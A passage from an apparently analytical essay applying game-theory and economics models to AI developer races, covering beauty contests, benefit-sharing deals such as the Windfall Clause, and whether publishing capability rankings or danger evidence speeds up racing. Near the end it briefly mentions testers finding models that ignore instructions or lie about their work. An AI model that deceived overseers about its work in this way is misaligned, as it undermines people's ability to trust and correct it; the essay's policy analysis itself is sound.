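| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

When the public signal has a precision of 1/8, developers should give it a weight of one ninth, but they give it one third. Its errors then account for two thirds of the total loss. A poor public signal therefore leaves developers worse off than no public signal, and they do as well as they would without one only when its precision reaches 1/2.

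Each developer is acting reasonably. It knows that the others have seen *y*, but it doesn't know what their private signals were. At a public precision of 1/8, a developer's private signal gets 89 percent of the weight in its own estimate of θ, 79 percent in its estimate of the others' average estimate, and only 31 percent by the tenth level of guesses about guesses. The two developers in an earlier example followed a rough public report for the same reason.

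### Is a public signal ever that poor?

From the formula for the loss, Morris and Shin find that making the public signal slightly more precise does harm exactly when

α/β < (2*w* − 1)(1 − *w*)

More public information can leave everyone worse off only if *w* is above 1/2, meaning developers care more about matching each other than about being right. More precise private signals always help, and so does a more precise public signal if nobody has any private information. Morris and Shin, writing mainly about central banks, suggested that a bank whose audience was already well informed should say nothing more unless it could be very precise.

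The economist Lars Svensson thought Morris and Shin had misread their own result as a case against transparency. He titled his 2005 reply *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. The right-hand side of the condition is at most 1/8, which it reaches at *w* = 3/4, so making the public signal more precise does harm only if that signal is less than one eighth as precise as each person's private one. Few people would say a central bank's information is that imprecise compared with private information.

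Morris and Shin defended their warning in a rejoinder with Hui Tong. The limit of one eighth applies to small improvements in a signal that people already have. If the choice is between a signal and silence, the loss formula gives a condition that is easier to meet, and silence is better whenever α/β is below 2*w* − 1. At *w* = 3/4, silence is better than any public signal less than half as precise as the private signals. As *w* approaches 1, that threshold rises toward equal precision.

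One eighth the precision means typical errors only about 2.8 times as large. An outside panel's errors could easily be that much larger than a developer's when estimating how often the developer's unreleased model disobeys instructions. A gap that large is much less likely when estimating the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, because no company has much private evidence about that either.

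### When is it good to follow the crowd?

The harm from public information in this model depends on the assumption that matching others is worth nothing to the group. Suppose instead that mismatches do hurt the group, so that each developer loses *wL* and nobody subtracts *L̄*. Everyone behaves as before, since a single developer can't affect *L̄*. But with *w* = 3/4 and β = 1, a public signal with a precision of 1/8, which was harmful under the original assumption, now reduces the average loss from 1.75 to 1.

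Angeletos and Pavan (2007) generalize this in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*. They compare how strongly people align their choices in equilibrium with how strongly they should align them for everyone's benefit, given that they can't pool what they know. In the beauty contest, people align their choices too much, so relying more on a shared signal can hurt.

Angeletos and Pavan (2005), in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, an earlier version, separate the accuracy of people's information from how far they share the same errors. Their applications show how much the verdict on each depends on the setting:

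| Setting | More accurate information | More widely shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Investment where each firm's spending makes the others' more productive | Helps | Helps |
| Beauty contest | Usually helps | Can hurt |
| Competitive market where firms want to do what others don't | Helps | Hurts |
| Economy whose ups and downs would be largely wasteful even if everyone knew everything | Can hurt | Can hurt |

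In the investment case, firms coordinate too little because each ignores the benefit its spending brings to others. The last row is closest to the case of the two developers at *r* = 0.8. If full knowledge leads people to do the wrong thing, bringing them closer to full knowledge may make the outcome worse.

### Followers and missing tests

Even if matching others has real value, a public signal can hurt when people care more about matching some people than others. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, gives an example with three people. Bob and Carol care a great deal about matching each other. Ann wants to match Bob, but neither Bob nor Carol cares about matching her.

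Suppose Bob and Carol each put a weight of 0.95 on matching the other, Ann puts 0.4 on matching Bob, and private signals are 19 times as precise as the public one. Bob then gives the public signal 51 percent of the weight in his decision, though its precision justifies only 5 percent. He and Carol gain because they match each other better. But Ann must either copy Bob's mistakes or fail to match him, and her expected loss rises from 1.4 to about 1.9. If there are six or more followers like Ann, they lose more in total than Bob and Carol gain.

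The leading AI companies could be in the position of Bob and Carol, with smaller developers following their safety standards. If the leaders mostly watched each other, a noisy public report could move the whole industry further than it should. Murayama finds no such harm when everyone puts the same weight on matching others, however large that weight is.

Public information can also reduce how much people find out for themselves. In the model in Ui (2022), *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, people choose how much private information to acquire, and they acquire less when they have more public information. If they want to match each other's actions, they cut back so much that they know less in total. For example, if a government institute published its own assessment of every model, developers might do less testing and end up less well informed.

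This makes the harm in the beauty contest more likely than Morris and Shin thought, but Ui also finds that saying nothing is never the best policy, because people with no public information spend too much on finding things out. Another model, in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022), has an authority that doesn't know what private information costs and wants to guard against the worst case. In the beauty contest, a more precise public signal always improves that worst case. Regulators know little about what it costs a developer to investigate its own models, so this result seems more useful to them than the first.

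### Which of these does AI restraint resemble?

AI restraint doesn't look much like a beauty contest, because the decision to race or hold back has larger stakes than looking out of step. A developer that holds back while its rival races suffers a real loss, and so does everyone else affected by the damage. Some parts of safety policy may be closer to a beauty contest. A company that wants its published safety measures to look no weaker than its competitors' may copy a fashionable standard even though its own test results are evidence against it.

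If *r* is certain to be above 1, the developers' problem is more like investment with spillovers. Each developer's restraint makes restraint more attractive to the other and spares the other damage that the first doesn't take into account. They are therefore likely to coordinate too little, and accurate public evidence should help them as long as it gives them reason to expect restraint.

If *r* might be between 2/3 and 1, the problem resembles the wasteful economy. Developers who knew that *r* was in this range would race and harm themselves, so they can be better off not knowing.

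A race for a prize might instead resemble the contests that Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015) analyse, in which each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. They find that public information can help or hurt, depending on how sharply the cost of extra effort rises, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

More important, for now, is that most developers aren't holding back. Even OpenAI's September pause is over. Companies that would race anyway show little restraint, so accurate public evidence can't reduce it much and might increase it. The risk that such evidence makes the race worse would grow if the calls for pacing succeeded. If companies slowed down mainly because they didn't know how bad things could get, a trustworthy finding that *r* was 0.8 could restart the race.

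A penalty for racing could protect such an agreement. At *r* = 0.8, a developer gains 0.2 by racing if its rival holds back and 0.6 if its rival races. A penalty above 0.2 could preserve the agreement after the good news if each developer trusted the other to hold back. A penalty above 0.6 would preserve it even without that trust.

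## Does learning who will win destroy agreements to share the gains?

Two developers that both want to win can still agree, before either knows who will, that the winner will share the gains. Such a benefit-sharing agreement insures each developer against losing. News of who will win can make the agreement impossible to sign, because the expected winner no longer needs the insurance.

Suppose developers A and B are equally likely to win a prize of 100, and each values an amount of money at its square root. Winning the whole prize is then worth 10, so without a deal each developer has an expected value of 5. If they sign a contract to split the prize equally, each gets 50 whoever wins, which is worth about 7.07. Each developer therefore prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 100, which makes it *risk-averse*.

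If a forecaster who is never wrong names the winner before the developers sign, there is no deal, because the winner has no reason to share and the loser has nothing to offer in return. One developer gets a utility of 10 and the other gets 0. Each was equally likely to be named, so each had an expected utility of only 5 before the announcement. Each would have given up as much as 25 of its share of 50 to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed. If the forecaster speaks after they have signed a binding contract, the winner may regret signing, but each still gets a utility of 7.07.

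### Hirshleifer's argument

This loss is called the Hirshleifer effect after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In his example, each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good (a 60 percent chance) or 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit in a good year trades for 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year trades for 0.5.

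Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good is the only person who knows that claims to bad-year corn are worthless. He can sell claims to 80 units of it for 40 units of present corn, then use those to buy claims to another 133 units of good-year corn. His gain comes entirely from his neighbours, because nobody has grown any more corn. If everyone hears the news at once, prices change and each person ends up with the same corn as before. So individuals have a reason to spend money on advance knowledge that is worth nothing to the community.

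The community in this example is no worse off for hearing the news, because everyone faces the same harvest and has nothing to insure. If some people would instead do well in a good year and others in a bad one, they could insure each other, provided they traded before anyone knew which kind of year it would be. According to Hirshleifer, risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to say nothing until they had traded.

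Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, shows that better information makes everyone worse off in a competitive market for sharing risks if the market as a whole behaves like one imaginary person who owns everything. This condition holds for A and B, who value money in the same way and agree about the odds. An owner of both companies would get 100 whoever won, so they wouldn't care about the forecast, although A and B each would. A government that looked only at the total profits of its AI companies could therefore miss the harm.

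Hirshleifer himself notes a limit to his argument, which is that public news helps people plant the right crop when they can change what they produce. In *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, Eckwert and Zilcha (2003) weigh these better decisions, which they call the Blackwell effect, against the lost insurance. For example, if A and B knew early who would win, they might stop duplicating each other's work and increase the prize, but the prize would have to double to 200 to make up for the lost deal.

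### How much news can a deal survive?

Real forecasts of who will win are uncertain, so they usually shift a deal in the leader's favor without destroying it. If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, it will accept a guaranteed amount of no less than 100*p*², and the laggard will accept no less than 100(1 − *p*)². They can bargain over the rest.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the laggard accepts | Left to bargain over |
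|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

After a 90 percent accurate forecast, the leader could get anything from 81 to 99. Before the forecast, when each developer is equally likely to be the leader, the prospect of such a deal is worth between 5.5 and 6.7 to each, depending on how they would divide the difference of 18. That is better than no deal but worse than signing before the forecast. An equal split remains possible only until the leader's chance of winning passes about 71 percent.

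Confidence can prevent a deal even if no news arrives. If A and B each think they have a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 7.5 without a deal and turns down an equal split. Hirshleifer compares people with such beliefs to racehorse owners who are each sure of having the fastest horse. Together, the owners may spend $100 on a race even though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society.

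Private knowledge of who is ahead causes a different problem, which public news can solve. *Risk Sharing with Asymmetric Info* explains that a party facing little risk may be reluctant to share risks with a party that could be highly exposed. Suppose only A knows whether its chance of winning is 5, 50 or 95 percent, and B considers each equally likely. A would refuse an equal split if its chance were 95 percent, so if A is willing to sign, B infers that A's chance is 5 or 50 percent. B's own chance is then 72.5 percent on average, so B refuses. If an evaluator announced that A's chance was 50 percent, both would sign.

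So an equal split needs more than secrecy about who is ahead. It is easiest to agree on while the developers themselves don't know.

### Why news about a common danger is different

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that leaves both developers with nothing, whoever wins. An equal split is then worth about 5.66 to each. If a tester tells them before they sign whether the catastrophe will happen, they still sign whenever there will be a prize to share, so the average remains 5.66. They lose no insurance by learning this, because neither could have compensated the other for a catastrophe that struck both. The same was true of Hirshleifer's people who all faced the same harvest.

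The news could even help if it led them to avoid the catastrophe. It could also start a race, as a reassuring result does in the two-developer game, but that harm has nothing to do with insurance.

Some news concerns both the danger and who is ahead. If a tester finds a flaw in A's training method that B's method doesn't have, everyone learns of a danger and that B is more likely to win. A tester that wanted to protect negotiations over sharing the gains could immediately publish findings about flaws common to every developer's models, and wait to publish comparisons between developers until they had signed an agreement.

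### Sharing also weakens the motive to cut corners

Suppose developers A and B can each cut corners on safety. If only one does, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 percent. Each developer that cuts corners adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

| | Without a deal | With an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts corners | 5 each | 7.1 each |
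| One cuts corners | 6.3 for that developer, 2.7 for the other | 6.4 each |
| Both cut corners | 4 each | 5.7 each |

Both sides cut corners without a deal because they face a prisoner's dilemma. If they agree to split the prize equally, neither gains anything from being first, and cutting corners only puts the prize at risk.

Sharing only part of the gains can also help. In the two-developer game, an agreement that halved the gain from racing would double *r*, the expected damage relative to that gain. With *k* = 1/2, raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.6 would change the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in which restraint is risk-dominant.

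If a deal makes the race safer, the leader may sign it even when everyone knows who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends a model in which firms can develop AI faster by taking less care. Each firm promises to give part of its winnings to good causes, and the promises take effect only if every competitor has signed. The firms behind then have less to gain by winning and less reason to take risks, so the leader can take more care and still win.

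Suppose keeping the whole prize is worth 1 to the leader, a disaster is worth 0, and giving away the whole prize is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, so it is worth 0.60. Without a pledge to share, the leader is far enough ahead to win with a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.40. If all firms pledge about 71 percent of the prize, the leader can win with no risk, and its expected payoff rises to 0.71. If it had instead pledged the whole prize before learning its position, its expected payoff would be 0.60, so it would want to weaken the pledge but would still prefer it to none.

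Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon an early agreement altogether. Their result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since a safer race benefits the leader anyway. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without a deal would have no such reason to sign.

### Who would share what?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for collaborating early, while nobody knows which project will finish first. He used John Rawls's idea of a *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. As it becomes clearer which project will win, the front-runner has less selfish reason to share. Bostrom also suggested that companies promise to give away any profits above a very high ceiling.

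The proposals since then differ in who would sign, what they would share and what would hold them to it:

| Proposal | Who would sign? | What would they share? | What would make it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | AI companies, voluntarily | Part of any enormous profits, with humanity | A contract with the bodies that distribute the money |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI alone | Its help, with a rival close to AGI | OpenAI's word |
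| OpenAI's principles (2026) | OpenAI alone | Wide access to AI | OpenAI's word |
| Deals between states | The United States and other countries | Money, supervised access to AI, military protection | Treaties, inspections and assets held in escrow |

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked out Bostrom's suggestion in detail. Under its illustrative rates, a company that signed would give away 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of the world's economic output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If a company made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy might be worth $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion.

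That is only about a tenth of its profits, so these rates would do little to discourage a race. In the example from Bova and colleagues, a pledge of 10 percent would raise the leader's chance of avoiding disaster from 40 to about 43 percent. The losers would also be less insured than under an equal split, because the money would go to humanity rather than to them.

Early signing matters for legal reasons too. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same proposal, says that companies should sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. American courts judge a company's gifts by what they were likely to cost when the managers promised them. For a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million. At a 50 percent chance, it would have been about $32 billion, and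 shareholders could have challenged the promise much more easily. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that managers should become less willing to sign as their company's chance of a windfall grows.

In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" might trigger the promise. This is an unusual kind of sharing, because OpenAI would be helping the leader and the charter doesn't specify what OpenAI would get in return. The promise takes effect only when a rival is clearly ahead, so it can't work without news about who is ahead. But OpenAI also judges whether the rival shares its values, so it could keep competing by deciding that the rival doesn't.

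*November update*, by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, listed the promise as having survived OpenAI's restructuring. But Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported that it was missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. In the new principles, Altman expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" but doesn't promise to stop competing with them. He says OpenAI will explain any changes to its principles and wants to put AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which would spread some of the benefits but leave the profits with OpenAI.

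Deals between states would mostly be trades. In one kind of proposal, the United States would lead a coalition and share money, technology or supervised access to its models with countries that adopted safety rules and helped keep dangerous AI from spreading. Another would reward allies such as Taiwan for securing the supply of chips. A country with almost no chance of winning the race has little to offer in an agreement where each side promises to share its winnings, but it can still trade its cooperation. News of who is ahead therefore threatens these trades less than it threatens an agreement to split the gains equally. If the United States wanted China to stop developing the most advanced AI, it would probably have to share some power as well as money, because otherwise China would have no protection if the payments stopped.

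### Would the winner pay?

A company that owed money under the Windfall Clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might use loopholes, wear down its opponents in court or bribe officials to avoid paying. They suggest giving the bodies that distribute the money a stake in the company, making the company pay those bodies' legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court. None of this would work against a winner strong enough to ignore the courts. A country whose AI gave it overwhelming military power could also break a treaty.

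An unreliable deal can still be worth signing as insurance. If A and B think the winner is 50 percent likely to pay, signing is worth about 6 to each, compared with 5 without a deal. But the deal may not stop them from cutting corners. In the earlier example, a developer whose rival takes care will also take care only if it thinks the winner is at least 65 percent likely to pay.

The leader may also try to change the terms. If A signs an equal split and then learns that its chance of winning is 90 percent, it can expect 9 by breaking the contract and 7.07 by keeping it. B has no reason to agree to new terms, because a larger share for A means a smaller one for B. Whether the equal split survives then depends on whether the contract is enforceable.

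Companies can drop a term about AGI before it takes effect. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, but Willison (2026) noted on 27 April that this clause appeared to have ended. The clause divided rights between partners, not rivals, so this isn't a case of a leader escaping an agreement to share.

Promises that a company makes only to itself are even weaker. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one of the changes removed the word "safely" from the statement.

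Antitrust law may forbid the simplest deal, an equal split of the gains between AI developers. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had pooled their profits, partly because pooling reduced their incentive to compete. An equal split between AI developers is meant to reduce that incentive too. Congress exempted some profit-pooling arrangements for failing newspapers a year later, and it could make an exception for AI. A company that separately promised to give money to outsiders would run less legal risk, but a pledge that took effect only when every competitor had signed might look more like an agreement among competitors. Antitrust law is also a poor substitute for sharing because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, American law doesn't forbid a monopoly won without anticompetitive conduct.

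### What if developers don't want insurance?

Large companies may not be risk-averse. An investor with equal stakes in A and B would get the same return whichever won, so it would not need an equal split as insurance. If A and B valued money in proportion to its amount, they would not need that insurance either, since each would expect 50 with or without the split. They would still benefit from the split if it stopped them from cutting corners. With the same chances of winning and of catastrophe as before, each expects 40 when both cut corners, and 50 when they split the prize and neither cuts corners.

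A developer that mainly wants control is a harder case. If it values having all the power more than twice as much as having half, it prefers the gamble to an equal split. The Windfall Clause wouldn't change this, because it shares profits but leaves control of the AI with the company. For states, however, losing could mean domination by a rival. A state that fears this more than it wants to dominate should be willing to give up a lot for security.

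### Is it already too late?

A current lead doesn't settle who will win, so it needn't rule out a deal. Two risk-averse rivals who value a share of the gains at its square root could still agree to an equal split if neither thought its own chance of winning was above 71 percent. The limit is lower with more rivals. For four such developers it is 50 percent, though above that they might still agree on unequal shares. The odds may already be too uneven for an equal split between a leading developer and a small one, but not necessarily among the leaders.

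There may be more uncertainty about who is ahead between the United States and China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that neither the governments nor their companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties, so the state of the competition rarely becomes clear until an event reveals it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, for example, the gap turned out to be much narrower than many had thought. Such a surprise can make a deal easier, since a leader that learns its lead is small has more reason to insure against losing. But if each side knows much more about its own position than its rival does, either may take the other's willingness to sign as evidence of weakness.

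Leaving the two countries uncertain is also risky. In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states are more likely to miscalculate. The two sides could reduce both problems by agreeing on shares first and comparing their capabilities afterwards, but a government that believed it was ahead might insist on comparing before it signed.

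## Does knowing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

Knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous if the rivals turn out to be close and a small lead nearly guarantees victory. If the gap is wide, or if luck plays a large part in who wins, the same knowledge can make the race safer. Either effect can occur even between rivals who would never have agreed to share the gains.

In the two-developer game, news about who is ahead would change the gain from racing, because a developer level with its rival can gain a lot by cutting corners, while one far ahead or far behind gains little. News that the two are level therefore lowers *r* and can undermine mutual restraint, whereas sharing the gains can support it.

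### A race that the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

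Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, the teams' abilities differ so much that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose two teams are racing, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose total safety. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. But its AI would then fail one time in ten, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to about 0.49.

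If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because it would probably lose anyway and so gives up little by taking more risk. The stronger team always wins, and on average it runs a one-third risk of disaster.

Now suppose both capabilities are public, at 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0. The laggard could beat that with a safety level just below 0.2, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, for a score of 1.2, which the laggard could match only by taking no precautions. The leader therefore wins, with a 70 percent risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

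When µ is 2, three-quarters of races have a lead of less than 1, and the average risk is 42 percent. The next table gives the average risk from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, with *e* set to 1.

| Teams and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
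| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

These percentages are useful for comparing the columns, but they aren't forecasts, since the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

Publicity hurts more as µ grows because close races become rare more slowly than races in which every team is weak. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/µ². When capabilities are public, even a very strong winner takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ. Extra teams also bring the runner-up closer, with the average gap between the top two shrinking from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five.

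Making capabilities public can reduce the risk if the teams are less hostile. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both capabilities are public. When they are public, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose total safety, whereas a weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability still takes risks.

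### When luck helps decide the winner

In this model a team with the slightest advantage in score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous technology. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

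where the e being raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 60 percent chance of winning when *m* is 4 and a 73 percent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search many ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving something that already exists. Early in the race for the atomic bomb, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take.

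With enmity at 0.9, the model gives these risks of disaster when both capabilities are public:

| Gap in capability | Risk at *m* = 4 | Risk at *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

Public information therefore makes rivals more careful when it shows that they are far apart, and less careful when it shows that they are level. The loss of care between level rivals grows with decisiveness, because cutting corners is then more likely to change who wins. Two level rivals each choose a safety level equal to the smaller of 2/(*me*) and 1.

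Which effect is stronger on average depends on *m*. In the main example in the article, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, making capabilities public lowers the risk when *m* is below about 6 and raises it above that. Its formulas give the following averages:

| Decisiveness *m* | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
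| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No luck at all | 20% | 49% | 49% |

When luck matters more to who wins, evenly matched rivals quickly become more careful, because cutting corners on safety improves their chances less. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability is slower to become careful. It can't tell whether it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks.

In this example, making capabilities public increases the risk only when decisiveness is high. Even then, the increase is modest, about 5 percentage points when *m* is 10, and it disappears again when there is no luck at all. If µ were 2, though, the risk would increase even without luck, from 30 percent when each state knew only its own capability to 38 percent when both capabilities were public.

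Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser add to the danger, as it might if both sides ran risky tests during the race. Overall safety is then γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. In the earlier model γ is 1. If γ is 1/2, part of the benefit of a state's care comes when its rival wins, an outcome the state hardly values. With enmity at 0.9, the state gains only 55 percent as much from taking care as before. At *m* = 10, the risk when neither state knows any capability rises from 11 to 51 percent. The risk also rises in the other two conditions, partly because losers tend to be weaker and to take less care.

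### How well does history fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public information** | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up if it believed it was far behind. Instead, American leaders, who couldn't tell how far along the Soviets really were, built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40.

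The first part of this story fits the model, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was far ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Building more missiles also creates a different kind of risk from skipping safety precautions.

The space race fits better in one respect, because the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in public view in October 1957, and the United States then sped up its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. But Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this race was probably less dangerous than many others. Theorists picked all four cases to illustrate a model, so the cases can show how the model might apply but are weak evidence that it is right.

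### Should anyone publish capability rankings?

AI companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and independent groups combine such scores into capability indices. Leads at the top are short in 2026, so the leading companies mostly learn from these rankings that they are close, and in both models learning this makes a race more dangerous. DeepSeek's release of R1 likewise showed American and Chinese developers that they were close. A small developer may instead learn from the rankings that cutting corners wouldn't be enough to catch up.

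How dangerous this is depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. If progress comes mainly from training similar models with more computing power, a lead may be quite decisive. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, or if the company in second place can take the lead within a year, decisiveness is lower and rankings may do some good. Companies act on how decisive they believe a lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could itself make a race more dangerous, because companies that expect a small lead to decide the race have more reason to cut corners.

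A released AI system's benchmark score is also closer to capability minus safety than to capability as defined in either model, since a company can raise the score by being better at building AI or by spending less time on precautions. A company that sees a rival match its score can't tell which of the two explains the result. Scores also lag behind the AI systems that companies use internally.

Companies test their own models, so withholding rankings would at best replace public knowledge with private knowledge. It would not restore the safest condition, in which nobody knows any company's capability. In the example with µ at 1.44, moving from public to private knowledge would lower the risk by about 5 points if *m* were 10 and raise it by about 5 points if *m* were 4. Without a good estimate of *m*, the possible reduction in risk is a poor argument for secrecy, especially since governments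 and customers also use the rankings.

If companies knew that comparisons were published only when the gap was wide, they would take silence as a sign that they were close. The rule would then fail to keep the calming effect of publishing without the dangerous one. A developer who publishes only its good test results faces the same problem.

Release announcements can be more dangerous than rankings if rivals can't check them. A company that exaggerates its lead to discourage competitors takes the same risk Khrushchev took when he exaggerated Soviet missile strength. A rival that believes it is behind but doesn't know by how much may gamble on catching up. An independent test of the same model would at least show the rival whether it was far enough behind to stop trying.

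### What the two models leave out

The teams in both models know exactly how much danger each reduction in safety adds. Real developers don't, so a benchmark result showing that an AI system is more capable than expected may also change their view of the danger. A company might respond by taking more care, even though its rival is level with it.

In these models, each race also happens only once, and teams can't change their capabilities. Real companies see new rankings every few months and can respond by raising money, hiring researchers or copying the leader. They can also see how a rival behaved after the last ranking. Each model has a single equilibrium for each information condition (in two of the three, among equilibria where all teams follow the same rule), so there is no stag hunt in which publicity could help rivals expect restraint from each other.

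*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that decide when to deploy a risky technology. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader. This is consistent with the idea that close races are dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, so a ranking that showed a wide gap might not always be reassuring.

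Finally, the rivals cannot make an agreement in either model. *The IAEA Solution* studies pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two sides, so they may need some idea of that gap before they can negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their capabilities secret where enmity is high, but add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

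## When does public evidence of danger speed up a race?

Public evidence that AI is dangerous can speed up a race if developers take it as a sign that AI is powerful, or if each would rather run the risk itself than leave it to a rival. The same can happen if developers expect new rules and hurry to finish first, or if a public provocation makes both sides expect the worst. In all these cases people race despite being more afraid, whereas a reassuring test result can end restraint by reducing their fear.

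### Danger as a sign of power

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. An idea can create such a risk even without the details. A government that learns nuclear fission could power a bomb may work out the details for itself, and it is more likely to succeed once it knows that somebody else has built one. Discussing known facts can also do harm by drawing attention to them. If a country's experts keep discussing how to defend against viral weapons, its enemies may conclude that such weapons are worth developing.

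A report that an AI model can break into power stations shows that the model is valuable as well as dangerous, so it can raise both the expected damage and the gain from racing. In the two-developer game, *r* falls if the gain rises by a larger factor than the damage. Suppose *k* is 1/2 and the developers are in a stag hunt at *r* = 1.2. If the report doubles the expected damage and triples the gain, *r* falls to 0.8. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers race even though they are more frightened than before.

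Other evidence of danger should have the opposite effect. If testers find that a model ignores instructions or lies about its work, the model looks less useful as well as more dangerous, and both changes raise *r*.

### Trusting oneself more than a rival

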